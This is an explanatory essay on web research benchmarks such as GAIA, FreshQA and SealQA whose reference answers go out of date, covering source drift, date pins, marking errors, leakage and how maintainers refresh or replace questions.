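# Web research benchmarks whose correct answers change over time

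## What a web research question set is and why its answers expire

A web research question set is a collection of questions that researchers use to measure how well AI systems find information on the internet. These systems are agents, meaning language models that search and read web pages in several steps before they answer. Each question has a reference answer prepared in advance, and together these answers form the answer key. A judge, either a simple program or another language model, decides whether the agent's answer matches the reference answer. The score is the share of questions for which the judge finds a match.

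The method depends on the reference answers staying correct, and many do not. Prices, rankings and office-holders change, and website owners revise or delete pages, but the answer key still contains what the annotator wrote down. A stale answer is one that was once correct but no longer is. It can be in the key or come from the agent, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone. Builders of question sets have long known about this problem but disagree about how to handle it.

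### From the annotator's browser to the score

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presents 466 questions for general AI assistants, many of which require web browsing. One sample question asks for the actual enrollment, as listed on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) website, in a clinical trial on the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in acne patients that ran from January to May 2018. The annotator who wrote the question logged the steps to the answer. They found the NIH site through Google, searched it for "h pylori acne", narrowed the results to clinical trials, opened the matching trial, checked the dates, switched to "Tabular View" and scrolled down to the actual enrollment, which was 90. This took eight minutes. Two more people independently answer every GAIA question, and a verifier's sheet for this one also shows 90.

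Later, an agent receives the same question, with an instruction to finish with a number or as few words as possible. A program tidies the reply's formatting and checks for a near-exact match with 90. The program does not examine the agent's steps or open the NIH website, so it cannot detect a change to the page. If the page showed 88 when the agent read it and the agent reported 88, the agent would score zero.

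The classic version of ClinicalTrials.gov, the public trial register this question relies on, went offline on 25 June 2024, according to NLM Technical Bulletin's *A Modern ClinicalTrials.gov Website* (2024). Trial records on the new site have differently named tabs, including "Study Details" and a "Researcher View" that shows the registration data as tables (NLM Technical Bulletin, 2024). Sponsors can also modify a trial's record at any time, though earlier versions remain available, as the register's older help page, *How to Read a Study Record*, explains. The sponsor of a small trial that ended in 2018 has little reason to change the figure, so 90 is probably still correct, but the sponsor could change it without considering the effect on GAIA.

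### Four dates

Whether a grade is fair depends on when the annotator recorded the answer, when the agent ran, when the model's training data ended, and when the judge graded the reply.

The correct answer to "Who is the mayor of Paris?" changed when Anne Hidalgo left office on 28 March 2026. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) uses this event to test whether agents keep up with the news. Suppose an annotator stored her name as the correct answer in January. An agent that checked the city's website in February would give the same name and be marked correct. An equally careful agent in April would give her successor's name and be marked wrong, because the stored answer predates the change.

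A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. If the agent does not look anything up, its answer depends on that date. A model with a 2025 cutoff, for example, will answer "Hidalgo" from memory. Phukan and colleagues test each model only on events after its cutoff, so an up-to-date answer has to come from a search. But an agent with a search tool may not use it. On a set of requests for recommendations in which an obvious candidate had recently died, GPT-5.4 at its low effort setting ran no search 58.5% of the time.

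When a run is marked matters only if the answer key changes, because a run marked later may then be judged against different answers. The financial answers in *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) change daily, so the benchmark keeps a fixed snapshot of the key for each day and marks every run against the snapshot from the day of the run.

The marking date matters even more when the judge consults the live web. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) store no reference answers for the 77 everyday tasks in *EverydayBench*. Their judge checks an agent's claims against the pages the agent cited, as those pages stand at the time of marking. They marked the same replies three times, and the mean score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. Some of the fall may come from pages that had become unreachable rather than from facts that had changed, because the judge treats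 a claim as unverified when it cannot open the cited page.

### Three causes of expiry

The most obvious reason an answer expires is that the world has changed. "Who is the mayor of Paris?" is a time-sensitive question, meaning that its correct answer depends on when it is asked. Answers to such questions change at very different rates. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, sort 4,031 questions into twelve classes by how soon the answer is likely to change, from within an hour to never. The president of the United States changes every few years, for example, while the chemical symbol for gold stays the same. The rate can also vary for a single question. The leader of the Olympic medal table may change several times a day during the Games and then remain the same until the next ones. Piryani and colleagues class 1,121 of their questions as varying in this way.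 A language model assigned the classes, which matched human judgment about three times in four in a check of 240 questions, so they are only a rough guide. Even so, they show that a single expiry date for a whole question set would be wrong for most of its questions.

Source drift is a change to, or loss of, the page or database from which the annotator took the answer, while the fact itself stays the same. Mialon and colleagues advised building questions on trusted pages that were unlikely to vanish soon, such as Wikipedia, arXiv and Papers with Code, a site that collected the results of machine learning papers. Papers with Code disappeared in mid-2025, and some of its historical results tables are not fully recoverable, according to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026). If a question asks for the best score listed there for some image-recognition test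 at the end of 2022, the correct answer is the same, but an agent can no longer look it up where the annotator did. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said it would continue the project, but it accepts results only for models publicly available on its own platform, whereas Papers with Code took results reported anywhere. A successor table could therefore rank a different model first for the same date.

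A database's answers can change while it stays online. If a library catalogue adds articles from 2019 that it had missed, its count for 2019 rises, although the number of articles published that year hasn't changed. *GAIA-Verified* (anivenu, 2026), a one-person audit of GAIA's public questions, lists recomputed databases, records filled in after the fact and deleted pages among the reasons why once-correct answers had failed.

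The third cause is wording that doesn't say what date the question refers to. Another GAIA sample shows a pint of ice cream and asks how far its butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard, as reported by Wikipedia in 2020. The words "in 2020" are a date pin, which ties the question to one version of the page. Without them, the answer would change whenever the figure in the article changed. An annotator looking at one version can easily miss this, and Mialon and colleagues remark that such ambiguities are rarely obvious to the person who writes the question. Nobody disputes which name is right today after a change of mayor, but when a page has no date pin, the annotator and the agent can both defend their answers.

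Asking for the "latest" figure can still leave the intended date unclear. Wang and colleagues found that they had to distinguish three "clocks": the date of the test, the last day covered by the data request, and the date of the returned figure. On Monday 14 September 2026, the latest completed US trading session was that of Friday the 11th. A Chinese deposit rate of 1.30% was still current in September, although the observation dated from 15 January. For a thinly traded Hong Kong share, agents reported the most recent calendar day, when nobody had traded, but the question referred to the last day with any trades.

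### Two marking errors

A stale answer key causes two opposite errors. The first is marking a current answer wrong. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) give the example of SelfAware, a 2023 question set that lists China as the world's most populous country. The correct answer is now India, so a model that gives it loses the point. They found that this error affected over a tenth of the time-sensitive questions in more than half of the pairings of model and question set they tested.

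The second error is that an outdated answer earns credit. A model that answers "China" from memory matches the key, and the judge cannot distinguish it from a model that searched well when the answer was true. Together, the two errors can make an agent that checks its answer score below one that does not, which is the opposite of what a test of web research should show.

The error a stale answer key causes depends on the model's knowledge cutoff. Soon after a change, most models still have the old answer in memory, so the key rewards those that skip the search. As models with later cutoffs arrive, more of them will have the new answer in memory, and the key will penalise them whether or not they search. When source drift has removed the page but the past fact still holds, a model that recalls the figure should be marked correct, but the question no longer tests whether an agent can find it.

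It can be hard to tell whether an error of the first kind has occurred. *VideoGAIA* (2026), a set of questions that start from a video, counts Gemini-3.1-Pro as failing a question about a company's ownership because it followed a recent snippet when the reference answer was "NBCUniversal (Comcast)". That verdict is right if the question is about the owner at the time of the video, but if it is about the current owner, the agent's answer may have been more up to date than the reference.

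### Answers that were never right, and answers that leaked

A stale answer differs from an annotator's mistake in that it was correct when it was recorded. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to check the answer as of the recording date rather than the publication date, which can be much later. Jiang and colleagues point out that SelfAware drew on older collections, so some of its answers were already out of date when it appeared. In the GAIA audit, anivenu separates stale answers from annotator mistakes and adds a category unrelated to time. For example, GAIA's instructions forbid articles such as "the" in a reply, but two reference answers contain one, so an agent that followed the instructions could not match them. Outright annotator errors are a minority of the faults in the audit, behind staleness and question wording.

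A leaked answer may still be correct, but a model can repeat it without doing the research, because the answer was in its training data or appears online next to the question. Leakage raises scores, while staleness can raise or lower them. The usual check for leakage is a search-off test, in which the model must answer from memory. A correct answer in this test does not prove a leak. GPT-4 without any tools solved some of GAIA's browsing questions, mostly because it had memorised the separate facts that the answer combines. A leaked answer that has since gone stale still earns its point until someone corrects the answer key.

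### Five remedies

Builders often combine remedies. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which introduces a set of live web tasks called KNOWS, favours tasks that do not depend on the date, and its maintenance plan still includes regular manual checks of 23 web addresses and 20 tasks, replacements for tasks that break, and an archive of every earlier version. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) pairs a judge designed for answers that vary over time with a similar promise to repair or replace tasks. The basic approaches are these:

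1. Write questions that do not age, as GAIA's builders tried to do when they told annotators to choose answers that stay the same over time.
2. Keep the questions and refresh the answers, meaning that somebody checks and corrects the key on a schedule: annotators re-verify the answers in a set called FreshQA every week, as Phukan and colleagues note, while Wang and colleagues have a program recompute theirs every day.
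3. Replace the questions, as *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) proposes to do once a year, dropping those that most leading models can answer without web tools and generating new ones from more recent information.
4. Freeze the web by giving agents a snapshot of pages to search, which avoids the difficulty that *TimeWarp* (2026) raises about live sites, where the underlying data can change and make the expected outcome unreliable.
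5. Check each reply against web pages as they stand at the time of marking, as Huang and colleagues do with the pages that the agent cites.

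## Writing questions whose answers do not change

"Who won the men's football World Cup in 2018?" will have the same answer in 2040 as it has now. If every question in a set is like this, the answer key never needs updating. GAIA tries to apply this idea to web research, where it is harder because the agent has to find the answer on pages that other people control.

### GAIA's rules

Mialon and colleagues wanted fixed answers mainly to make marking easier. They meant to test agents on long, open-ended work, but people are slow to read the results, and a language model acting as grader brings its own biases. So they looked for questions that are laborious to answer but easy to check. They compare this to proof of work, a scheme in which a computer has to solve a hard problem whose solution others can verify quickly. A program can mark a single short answer quickly and consistently by matching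 it to the correct one, but it can't give credit for an answer that explains that a figure was later corrected, so the correct answer must not change.

In the annotators' instructions, the rule against changing answers also covered sources that might disappear. If the evidence might change, Mialon and colleagues advise pinning it to a date. The answer also was not allowed to appear in plain text on the web, so that an agent could not simply copy it.

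Two more annotators then answered each of 623 draft questions. Mialon and colleagues judged 68% of the drafts good as written, meaning that both new annotators reached the original answer, or that one did and the other had made a mistake. The share fell from 75% at the easiest of GAIA's three levels to 47% at the hardest. They write that the remaining questions generally needed only a simple fix, but they appear to have discarded most of them. About 424 drafts were good as written and the final set has 466 questions, so they can have fixed only about 40 of the other 200 unless they also dropped good ones. They estimate that each question took two hours of annotator time, or more than 900 hours for the set.

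This check catches ambiguous questions well but often misses those whose answers will go out of date. Three people who look at the same page in the same month will agree on a figure that is due to change next year. They will notice that the question lacks a date only if someone edits the page between their visits.

Mialon and colleagues write that they found GAIA robust to changing web pages in practice because they had used evidence that was likely to last. But later in the paper they write that GAIA is "likely to decay over time", either because answers leak into training data or because information disappears from the web. They call static benchmarks "broken benchmarks in the making" and suggest that removing broken questions and adding new ones every year might be important.

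The two statements are compatible if one is about months and the other about years. But Mialon and colleagues made the claim of robustness in November 2023, when the questions were new, and gave no count of rechecked answers to support it. The forecast of decay has held up better. Papers with Code, one of their three examples of a lasting source, shut down only 20 months after the paper appeared, though its data remained public, according to Coursera. anivenu later judged 27 of GAIA's 165 public questions defective, for reasons including ageing.

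There is little sign of the yearly revision. The *GAIA dataset* page on Hugging Face lists the questions in folders labelled 2023, and the October 2025 update announced there concerns the file format. The answers to 300 questions are private, which helps keep them out of training data but also prevents outsiders from checking whether they are still correct.

### What the sample questions leave open

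The three sample questions in the GAIA paper show how much the wording can vary even among examples that the builders chose to display.

The clinical trial question includes a date range, January to May 2018, but only to identify the trial. No date is given for reading the record, so the correct answer is effectively whatever the record shows when the agent opens it, and that can change if the sponsor updates the record. The annotator could have prevented this by adding "as of August 2023" to the question.

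The ice cream question is pinned to Wikipedia in 2020, and Wikipedia keeps its old versions, so an agent can still find the text. But editors may change an article many times in a year, and the question specifies neither the article nor the revision. If somebody corrected the butterfat figure in June 2020, two answers would be defensible. The question also asks what Wikipedia said about the regulation, so the reference answer, +4.6, would remain correct even if Wikipedia had the standard wrong in 2020. This makes the answer very durable, but few people would want to know what Wikipedia said about the standard that year.

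The hardest sample question begins with NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006, which shows two astronauts. The agent has to identify the one who appears smaller, find the NASA astronaut group he belonged to, and work out which member of that group had spent the least time in space "as of August 2023", leaving out anyone who never flew. The reference answer is White, with 5,876 minutes. Edward White died in 1967, and the only member of his group who never flew had died the year before, so the answer was settled more than fifty years before August 2023 and the question did not need a date. The question does not specify a source for the flight times. An agent that uses a list rounded to the nearest hour will get the right astronaut but the wrong number of minutes, and GAIA's program will mark the reply wrong.

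Mialon and colleagues concede that details like these make some questions sound unnatural. They write that a real user would ask something vaguer, and that a useful assistant would cite its sources or pick the most trustworthy one. They kept the details because a vaguer question would have more than one correct answer.

### How a date pin changes the task

To answer the ice cream question as written, an agent has to open the right Wikipedia article, go to its revision history, choose a version from 2020 and read the figure there. An ordinary search leads to the current article. If a site does not publish its own history, the agent needs a web archive that saved a copy near the right date.

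*OWL* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that divides a task among several specialised agents. Its web agent can search Google, browse pages, and look up past versions of pages through Wikipedia's revisions and web archives. The best version of the system correctly answered 69.70% of GAIA's public questions. The paper reports no run without the archive tools, so it is unclear how much they contributed. With GPT-4o, the full system scored 60.61% and a single agent with the same tools scored 37.58%, so the tools alone do not account for the full system's score.

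An agent can correctly answer a question about an old version of a page without looking at that version. If an article gives the same butterfat figure today as it did in 2020, an agent that ignores the date and reads the current version will match the answer key. A question pinned to a past date tests archive search only if the relevant part of the page has since changed, and the question writer can't know whether it will.

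As time passes, a question pinned to a date can also become partly a test of memory, even though its answer key stays correct. If a question asked about a recently changed fact "as of August 2023", any model answering it that month would have needed to look the fact up. A model with a 2026 knowledge cutoff may well have the answer in its training data.

### Settled facts without date pins

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions designed to test what models know, not how well they search. Its rules about time are nevertheless more explicit than GAIA's. Writers could not ask who Meredith's partner is in the television series *Grey's Anatomy*, because a new season could change the answer, but they could ask who her partner was in Season 13. They also could not pin a question to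 a date by simply adding "as of 2023", because Wei and colleagues thought this would make the set contrived.

The distinction matters even more for a web research set. Season 13 is over, and a page written ten years later can still describe what happened in it. But a question worded "as of 2023" depends on information that the next edit of the page may remove. If a question is tied to a finished event, the agent doesn't need an archive to answer it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a later benchmark, applies a similar idea. It accepts static facts, such as the capital of France, and facts with a time in the question, such as who was US president in 1995, which plenty of current pages include.

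Wei and colleagues also used ChatGPT to screen the drafts for answers that might change, and the writers revised the questions it flagged. A second person then answered each question without seeing the original answer and judged whether the answer would stay the same over time. If that person said no, Wei and colleagues removed the question. GAIA's validators only had to reach the same answer, so a question with a clear but temporary answer could pass.

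Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the finished SimpleQA questions, and from the results estimated that about 3% of the set had real faults. The most common were ambiguous wording, reputable sources that contradicted each other and questions with several correct answers. The answer key was new at the time, so this estimate can't show how well the rules against ageing worked. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) introduces a cleaned set of 1,000 of the original questions and gives incorrect reference answers as one reason for the revision.

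BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult web-search questions from 2025, relies on settled facts because of how its questions were written. According to *LakeQA* (2026), its annotators started with a known fact and added conditions until that fact was the only answer. They checked that up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer and that leading models failed to find it. If another person could find it within ten minutes, they made the question harder. None of these checks tests whether the answer could change, but conditions are easier to add when they concern the past. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) quotes a typical question, which asks for the name of a learning institution, given a three-day event it held in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003.

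A question built this way can still expire if one of its conditions stops being true. Suppose one clue is that a novelist has published exactly nine books. When the tenth comes out, the novelist no longer fits the description, even though the stored name has not changed. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) made stability an explicit requirement for *K-BrowseComp*, a Korean question set modeled on BrowseComp. They checked that each of its 300 handwritten questions had an answer that does not change over time and that the intermediate facts could be recovered from public pages. They also investigated by hand whenever a model gave a definite answer that differed from the key, which is a low-effort way to find a second valid answer that the annotator missed.

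### Sorting questions automatically

Human checks of this kind are slow, and Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, trained a small classifier to replace some of them. It predicts whether the answer to a question is "evergreen", meaning that it stays the same over time, or may change. Linguists labelled factual queries to an AI chat assistant, and the researchers added artificial evergreen questions to balance the data. The resulting dataset has 4,757 questions in seven languages, including 1,270 reserved for testing.

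The classifier achieved an average F1 score of 0.906, and 0.913 in English. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Pletenev and colleagues report that random guessing scores 0.637. The best general-purpose model they tried, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.875, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.807, so a benchmark builder without the classifier could get fairly close by prompting a general-purpose model.

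Many of the mistakes involve superlatives and living people. The classifier labeled "How many works has Stephen King written?" and "What is the most popular social network in the world?" as having permanent answers, but labeled the area of Liechtenstein as something that might change. Some errors come from missing knowledge about the world. For example, whether the list of an actor's films is final depends on whether the actor is alive, and that information isn't in the question.

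It wrongly rejected evergreen questions twice as often as it accepted ones whose answers change. For a builder, losing a good question is the less harmful mistake, because writing a replacement takes about two hours at GAIA's rate, while a bad question that stays in the set can distort scores for years.

Pletenev and colleagues also applied the method to six older question sets and found that, on average, 10% of the questions had answers that could change. Natural Questions had the highest share, at 18%. These figures may be too high because the classifier tends towards false alarms, and they include many questions whose answers have not yet changed. Other answers have changed, such as the number of teams in the Greek Super League, which one set gives as 18 but which was 14 by 2025.

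A yes-or-no label is less useful to a builder who only needs the set to last three years, because an answer that changes every decade might be acceptable. Models are much worse at predicting how soon an answer will change than whether it will. Piryani and colleagues asked six open models to choose among their twelve classes without worked examples. The most accurate model chose the expected class 40% of the time, and another came within one class 76% of the time. The best current models are well ahead of these six and may do better, but the results give little support for using a model to assign each question an expiry date.

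### What durable questions leave out

The main objection to using only questions with fixed answers is that people often want to know things that change. Most of the queries Pletenev and colleagues originally collected had changing answers, so they had to generate 1,449 artificial evergreen questions to balance the training set. The queries came from internal testing of the assistant, so the mix among the general public may be different, but prices, office-holders and latest releases are probably not a minor part of what people look up. A benchmark builder who follows GAIA's rules strictly has to leave these questions out or add a date that the user would never have mentioned.

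Leaving out questions whose answers change also makes a benchmark a weaker test of whether an agent knows when to search. Pletenev and colleagues gave GPT-4o 400 questions, half with lasting answers and half with changing ones, and recorded when it searched the web. Whether the answer could change predicted whether it searched much better than any measure of model uncertainty they tried. An agent that doesn't search when a fact may have changed can give users outdated answers, and questions about settled facts give it few chances to make that mistake. *LiveBrowseComp* goes further, arguing that a model with enough stored knowledge could answer a typical BrowseComp question without searching at all.

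A benchmark builder can make a question with a stable answer hard by choosing a fact that few pages mention. The answers in K-BrowseComp are stable, but GPT-5.5 found only 45.67% of them when Lee and colleagues allowed it ten searches per question, compared with a reported 84.4% on BrowseComp. Some failures came from poor searches or from pages that the models could not read properly. Such questions become easier if later models train on the pages that mention these facts or on leaked answers.

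The best reason to accept the narrower range of questions is that a fixed answer key allows comparisons across years. GPT-4 with plugins scored 15% on GAIA in 2023, and the best version of OWL scored 69.70% on GAIA's public questions in 2025. The key stayed the same, so most of a rise this large must come from better agents or leaked answers. With a refreshed set like FreshQA, a score can also rise because this year's facts are easier to find. Similarly, Wei and colleagues required every SimpleQA question to be answerable as of 31 December 2023 so that they could fairly compare models with different knowledge cutoffs up to that date.

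I find this reply convincing for measuring progress in patient, multi-step searching, but much less so for predicting whether an agent will name the current mayor. Even measuring progress requires what agents can find online to stay the same, as well as the answer key. Hu and colleagues blocked several websites during their tests because some of GAIA's answers had leaked online. Without such a block, an agent could copy an answer that an agent in 2023 had to work out. Another might fail because a page available in 2023 has since disappeared.

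## Keeping the questions and having people update the answers

A question set can ask who the mayor of Paris is, as long as somebody updates the stored answer when the mayor changes. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach with FreshQA, a set of 600 questions first released in October 2023. The questions stay the same, and the maintainers aim to update the answers every week.

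Researchers and paid freelancers wrote the questions. Vu and colleagues encouraged them to ask about recent knowledge and to make the questions resemble ordinary search queries, which often concern the changing facts that GAIA's rules exclude. Some questions need a single fact, such as who runs Tesla. Others need two. To say which country the Wimbledon women's champion plays for, an agent first has to find out who she is.

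### Four classes of question

Vu and colleagues sorted the questions by how often the answer changes and put questions based on a false premise in a separate category. The answers below are those printed in the paper.

| Class | When the answer changes | Example | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | Almost never | What breed of dog was Queen Elizabeth II famous for keeping? | Pembroke Welsh Corgi |
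| Slow-changing | Over several years | How many vehicle models does Tesla offer? | Six |
| Fast-changing | Within a year or less | Which game won the Spiel des Jahres (a German board game prize) most recently? | Dorfromantik, in 2023 |
| False-premise | Depends on the premise | In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open? | He did not play, because of his vaccination status |

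Each class started with 150 questions. Vu and colleagues set aside 25 from each for future use and tested models on the other 500.

A question can move from one class to another. "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" has a false premise while he is unmarried, and would become fast-changing if he married again. Another question is how much longer the basketball player Brittney Griner will spend in a Russian prison. It was reasonable until her release in December 2022, and since then the correct answer has been that she is free.

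### Relaxed and strict marking

FreshQA has two marking modes. Relaxed marking gives credit if the main answer is right, even if other details are wrong or out of date. Strict marking requires every claim in the reply to be accurate and current. One model correctly named Djokovic as the winner of tennis's biggest single-tournament prize, but said he won it at the 2021 Australian Open instead of the 2022 ATP Finals. Its reply passed only under relaxed marking.

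The strict rules also deny credit to a model that gives the number of United Nations members as 193 "as of my knowledge cutoff date in September 2021", because the reader can't tell whether the figure still holds. The same caveat is acceptable in a reply about the first footballer to score 100 international goals, because that answer can't change. In both modes, a model has to point out a false premise explicitly, so "zero" is not an acceptable reply when the question is how many times Jeremy Corbyn has been prime minister.

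Neither mode shows whether an agent looked anything up. Vu and colleagues point out that a model trained in 2020 could name *Succession* as the latest winner of the Emmy for best drama and still be right when they wrote, because the series had won again. The model would get credit for its outdated knowledge even if someone had updated the answer key that morning.

Two of the researchers independently marked 100 replies and agreed on 99% of them under relaxed marking and 96% under strict marking. The researchers also built FreshEval, a language model judge that works from marked examples. Its marks matched the human markers' about 96% of the time in both modes.

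The scores in the paper are now mainly of historical interest. Under strict marking in 2023, GPT-4 scored 28.6% from memory and 75.6% when Vu and colleagues put Google results into its prompt. With those results, it got 59.2% of the fast-changing questions right, compared with 94.4% of the never-changing ones. Researchers still use the set. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of five models on the 500 questions, and each model did best with its own built-in search.

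### One refresh, step by step

The people who wrote FreshQA's questions prepared for later updates by recording, for each question, a supporting web page and the year in which the answer last changed. Vu and colleagues added other acceptable wordings of the answer and a date for its next review. They left out questions whose answers would probably change more than once a week, since a weekly check could not keep up with them.

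One question asks for the age of the world's oldest verified living person, which was 116 when the paper was written. Maria Branyas Morera, who held the title, was born on 4 March 1907, so a maintainer could schedule a review for her next birthday. Her death would also change the answer, but a maintainer couldn't schedule a review for that in advance. A maintainer would have to notice the news, or a user would have to report it by commenting on the spreadsheet or sending an email. The project promises updates "weekly or upon request" for this reason.

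The maintainers then publish the answer key as a new Google spreadsheet with the date in its title. They link to it at the top of the project page, announce when the next version is due, and move the previous link to a list of older versions. Anyone who wants to know what counted as correct on 3 June 2024 can open the version with that date, although the spreadsheet's owner could have edited it since.

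Under the project's instructions, users copy the latest spreadsheet, paste in their model's replies and run FreshEval. This works if they grade the replies in the same week that the model searched. Otherwise, they should use the version of the spreadsheet that was current at the time of the search.

A FreshQA score is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know the dates of the key and the run, the marking mode, the judge, and whether the score covers all 600 questions or only the 500 test questions. For example, with 15 search results per question, GPT-4 scored 79.0% under relaxed marking in 2023 and 80.6% on 5 February 2024. Between the two tests, Vu and colleagues switched to a newer GPT-4, corrected the key and replaced the human markers with FreshEval, so any of these changes could explain the 1.6-point rise. Questions changing class contributed little, since the published percentages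 imply that the number of fast-changing test questions only went from 125 to 127.

NVIDIA's *FreshQA Evaluator*, a guide to running the test with the company's software, describes the file a user has to supply, with up to ten accepted answers per question, but doesn't specify a dated version. Its sample answers include Friedrich Merz as German chancellor and 54 as Elon Musk's age, so they date from the end of June 2025 or later.

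A language model judge won't necessarily correct for an outdated answer key. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), for example, instructs its judge to grade against the supplied answers and not to replace them.

### Whether the weekly schedule has held

The public record of releases is good up to May 2025. A copy of the project's readme on Ecosyste.ms, *freshllms/freshqa*, lists 54 versions from 26 February 2024 to 6 May 2025, or one every eight days on average. In an older copy of the page from FreshLLMs itself, the maintainers promised a version for 4 November 2024, and the later list shows that they released it that day.

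However, two versions each came two weeks after the previous one, and nearly seven weeks passed between the versions of 18 December 2024 and 3 February 2025. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as US president on 20 January, so for two weeks the newest answer key predated the change.

For a rough estimate of how much a gap can matter, suppose that each of the 125 fast-changing test questions gets a new answer once a year, at a random time. With weekly checks, about one answer would be stale on a typical day. By the end of a 47-day gap, about 16 would be stale, or 3% of the test set, which is larger than many of the differences researchers report between models.

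Releases continued after May 2025. Wizwand's *SOTA Factuality-based Question Answering benchmarks and papers with code*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists a FreshQA version dated 24 November 2025. This shows the project was still active, but not that it was still publishing every week. Phukan and colleagues' mention of weekly checks in 2026 may simply repeat the project's stated policy.

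### SealQA and conflicting search results

FreshQA's questions are fairly easy once an agent finds a current page. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses questions for which a search returns contradictory or useless pages. The set has 254 hard questions, including a core of 111 called Seal-0. A question entered the core only if several models, with and without web access, had failed it on all of 10 to 15 attempts. A third version gives the model many documents, only one of which contains or implies the answer.

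Changing facts naturally cause such conflicts, because old pages stay online. One question asks for the most recent award that Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won together for their work on neural networks. Most search results mention the 2018 Turing Award, but the correct answer when Pham and colleagues wrote was the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering. An agent has to compare dates, because counting how many pages agree would give the wrong answer.

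About 69% of the 254 questions have answers that can change, including 25% that typically change within a year. OpenAI's o3 model, with search, got 39.2% of the never-changing questions right and 17.2% of the fast-changing ones. When Pham and colleagues put search results into the prompt of DeepSeek-R1, its score on fast-changing questions rose from 6.2% to 7.8%, but its score on never-changing questions fell from 32.9% to 15.2%. An outdated answer key would also lower scores on fast-changing questions, so such scores are meaningful only if the key was current on the day of the test.

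The upkeep resembles FreshQA's. Writers had to cite regularly updated pages for questions about recent facts, and each question has a date for its next review. Pham and colleagues excluded answers that change too often and promised regular, versioned updates, but set no weekly schedule. They have kept at least part of that promise, since VT LLMs, the Virginia Tech group that hosts the set on Hugging Face, updated its files twice in the spring of 2026. Those updates may have changed answers or only formatting. The files still had 619 rows, the original total for the three versions, so the group does not appear to be adding questions.

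Updating a SealQA answer can take research. One question asks how many offices Google has opened across Asia-Pacific, Africa and the Middle East since the start of 2022. The stored answer, 11, is the difference between two versions of a Wikipedia list, which showed 23 offices at the start of 2022 and 34 at the time of writing. A maintainer has to count the current list again at every review. The subtraction is also correct only if Google closed no offices in between. If it closed two, it opened 13, and repeating the subtraction would leave the answer wrong.

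Pham and colleagues also tested five researchers who had not written the questions. Each tried a sample of 50, with unlimited use of Google and 15 minutes per question. On average they got 38.8% right. When they were given five links per question, one of which led to the answer, the average rose only to 50.4%. The maintainers have an easier job, because they know which page to open and have the original explanation, but a newcomer who took over the question set could easily introduce errors.

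### How often an answer changes, and how steadily

FreshQA puts a yearly board game prize and the top film at the box office, which changes weekly, in the same fast-changing class. Piryani and colleagues use twelve classes, which would separate the two. Their taxonomy sorts questions by recency, which is the expected time until the answer next changes, and by stationarity, which is whether that expected time stays the same in different circumstances.

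FreshQA includes the question "Is Tesla's stock price above $200 a share?" If the price is $400, the answer will probably last for months. If it is $201, the answer could change several times in one morning. Because the rate of change varies over time, a maintainer can't use a single label such as "fast-changing" to decide when to watch the question closely. The question could also meet the rule against answers that change more than once a week when somebody writes it, but break that rule a year later.

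Piryani and colleagues criticise FreshQA and similar sets for treating answers as either current or outdated, without modelling how often they change. This is too harsh on FreshQA, which sorts questions into three classes by rate of change and gives each question a review date. Their stronger point is that these classes don't record the circumstances in which an answer starts to change faster.

Their labels are less precise than the taxonomy suggests. They asked Llama 3.3, an open language model, to classify each question 13 times. If it gave more than one class, they labelled the question non-stationary, even when three other models had voted that its rate of change was steady. But a model may also vary its answer because it is unsure, so some questions labelled non-stationary may just be hard to classify. A question labelled stationary may also not change at a steady rate. They give "Who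 is the CEO of Twitter?" as an example of a stationary question whose answer seldom changes, yet three people held the post between October 2022 and June 2023.

A maintainer would benefit from storing a condition along with the review date, such as a daily check of the medal table while the Olympics are on. Piryani and colleagues' results suggest that the models they tested could not have set such schedules reliably, though newer models may well do better. They gave Gemma 3, the best of their six models at this task, the same question in two contexts that called for different classes. With worked examples in the prompt, it chose correctly 47% of the time in the first context and 45% in the second, but it got both right for only 15% of questions. If the two results were independent, that figure would be about 21%, so the model seems to have often kept the same class when the context changed.

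### What people catch, and what the work costs

The best argument for human maintainers is that they can notice changes that no database records as changes. In January 2023, the US National Hurricane Center revised Hurricane Katrina's death toll from 1,800 to 1,392. A classifier could reasonably label a question about a 2005 storm as permanent, but a maintainer who follows the news would know that the answer had changed. FreshQA has a question about this revision that wrongly describes it as an increase, so the stored answer must correct that error and give the number. A program that recomputes answers from a data feed would need somebody to anticipate that case.

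The people updating the answers also have to decide what counts towards them. FreshQA's answer key counts six Tesla models, including the Semi, a lorry that few private buyers would consider. If Tesla stops taking orders for a model but keeps it on its website, they have to decide whether the answer is now five.

A person who checks answers can overlook a question whose wording is out of date. NVIDIA's sample includes "Which country has President Joe Biden visited the most during his presidency so far?" alongside answers from mid-2025 or later, months after he left office. The stored answer, the United Kingdom, may still be right, but "so far" implies that he is still president. Under FreshQA's own rules, the maintainers should probably have reworded the question or moved it to the false-premise class.

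Updating answers takes less work than writing new questions. SealQA's questions took more than an hour each on average, and six researchers spent eight months on the set. If checking an answer takes two minutes, a maintainer could go through FreshQA's roughly 150 fast-changing questions in five hours. But the maintainers have to repeat this every week for as long as anyone uses the set, and it brings them no new publication. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) instead replaces its questions with new ones drawn from recent news, partly so that models can't answer from memory.

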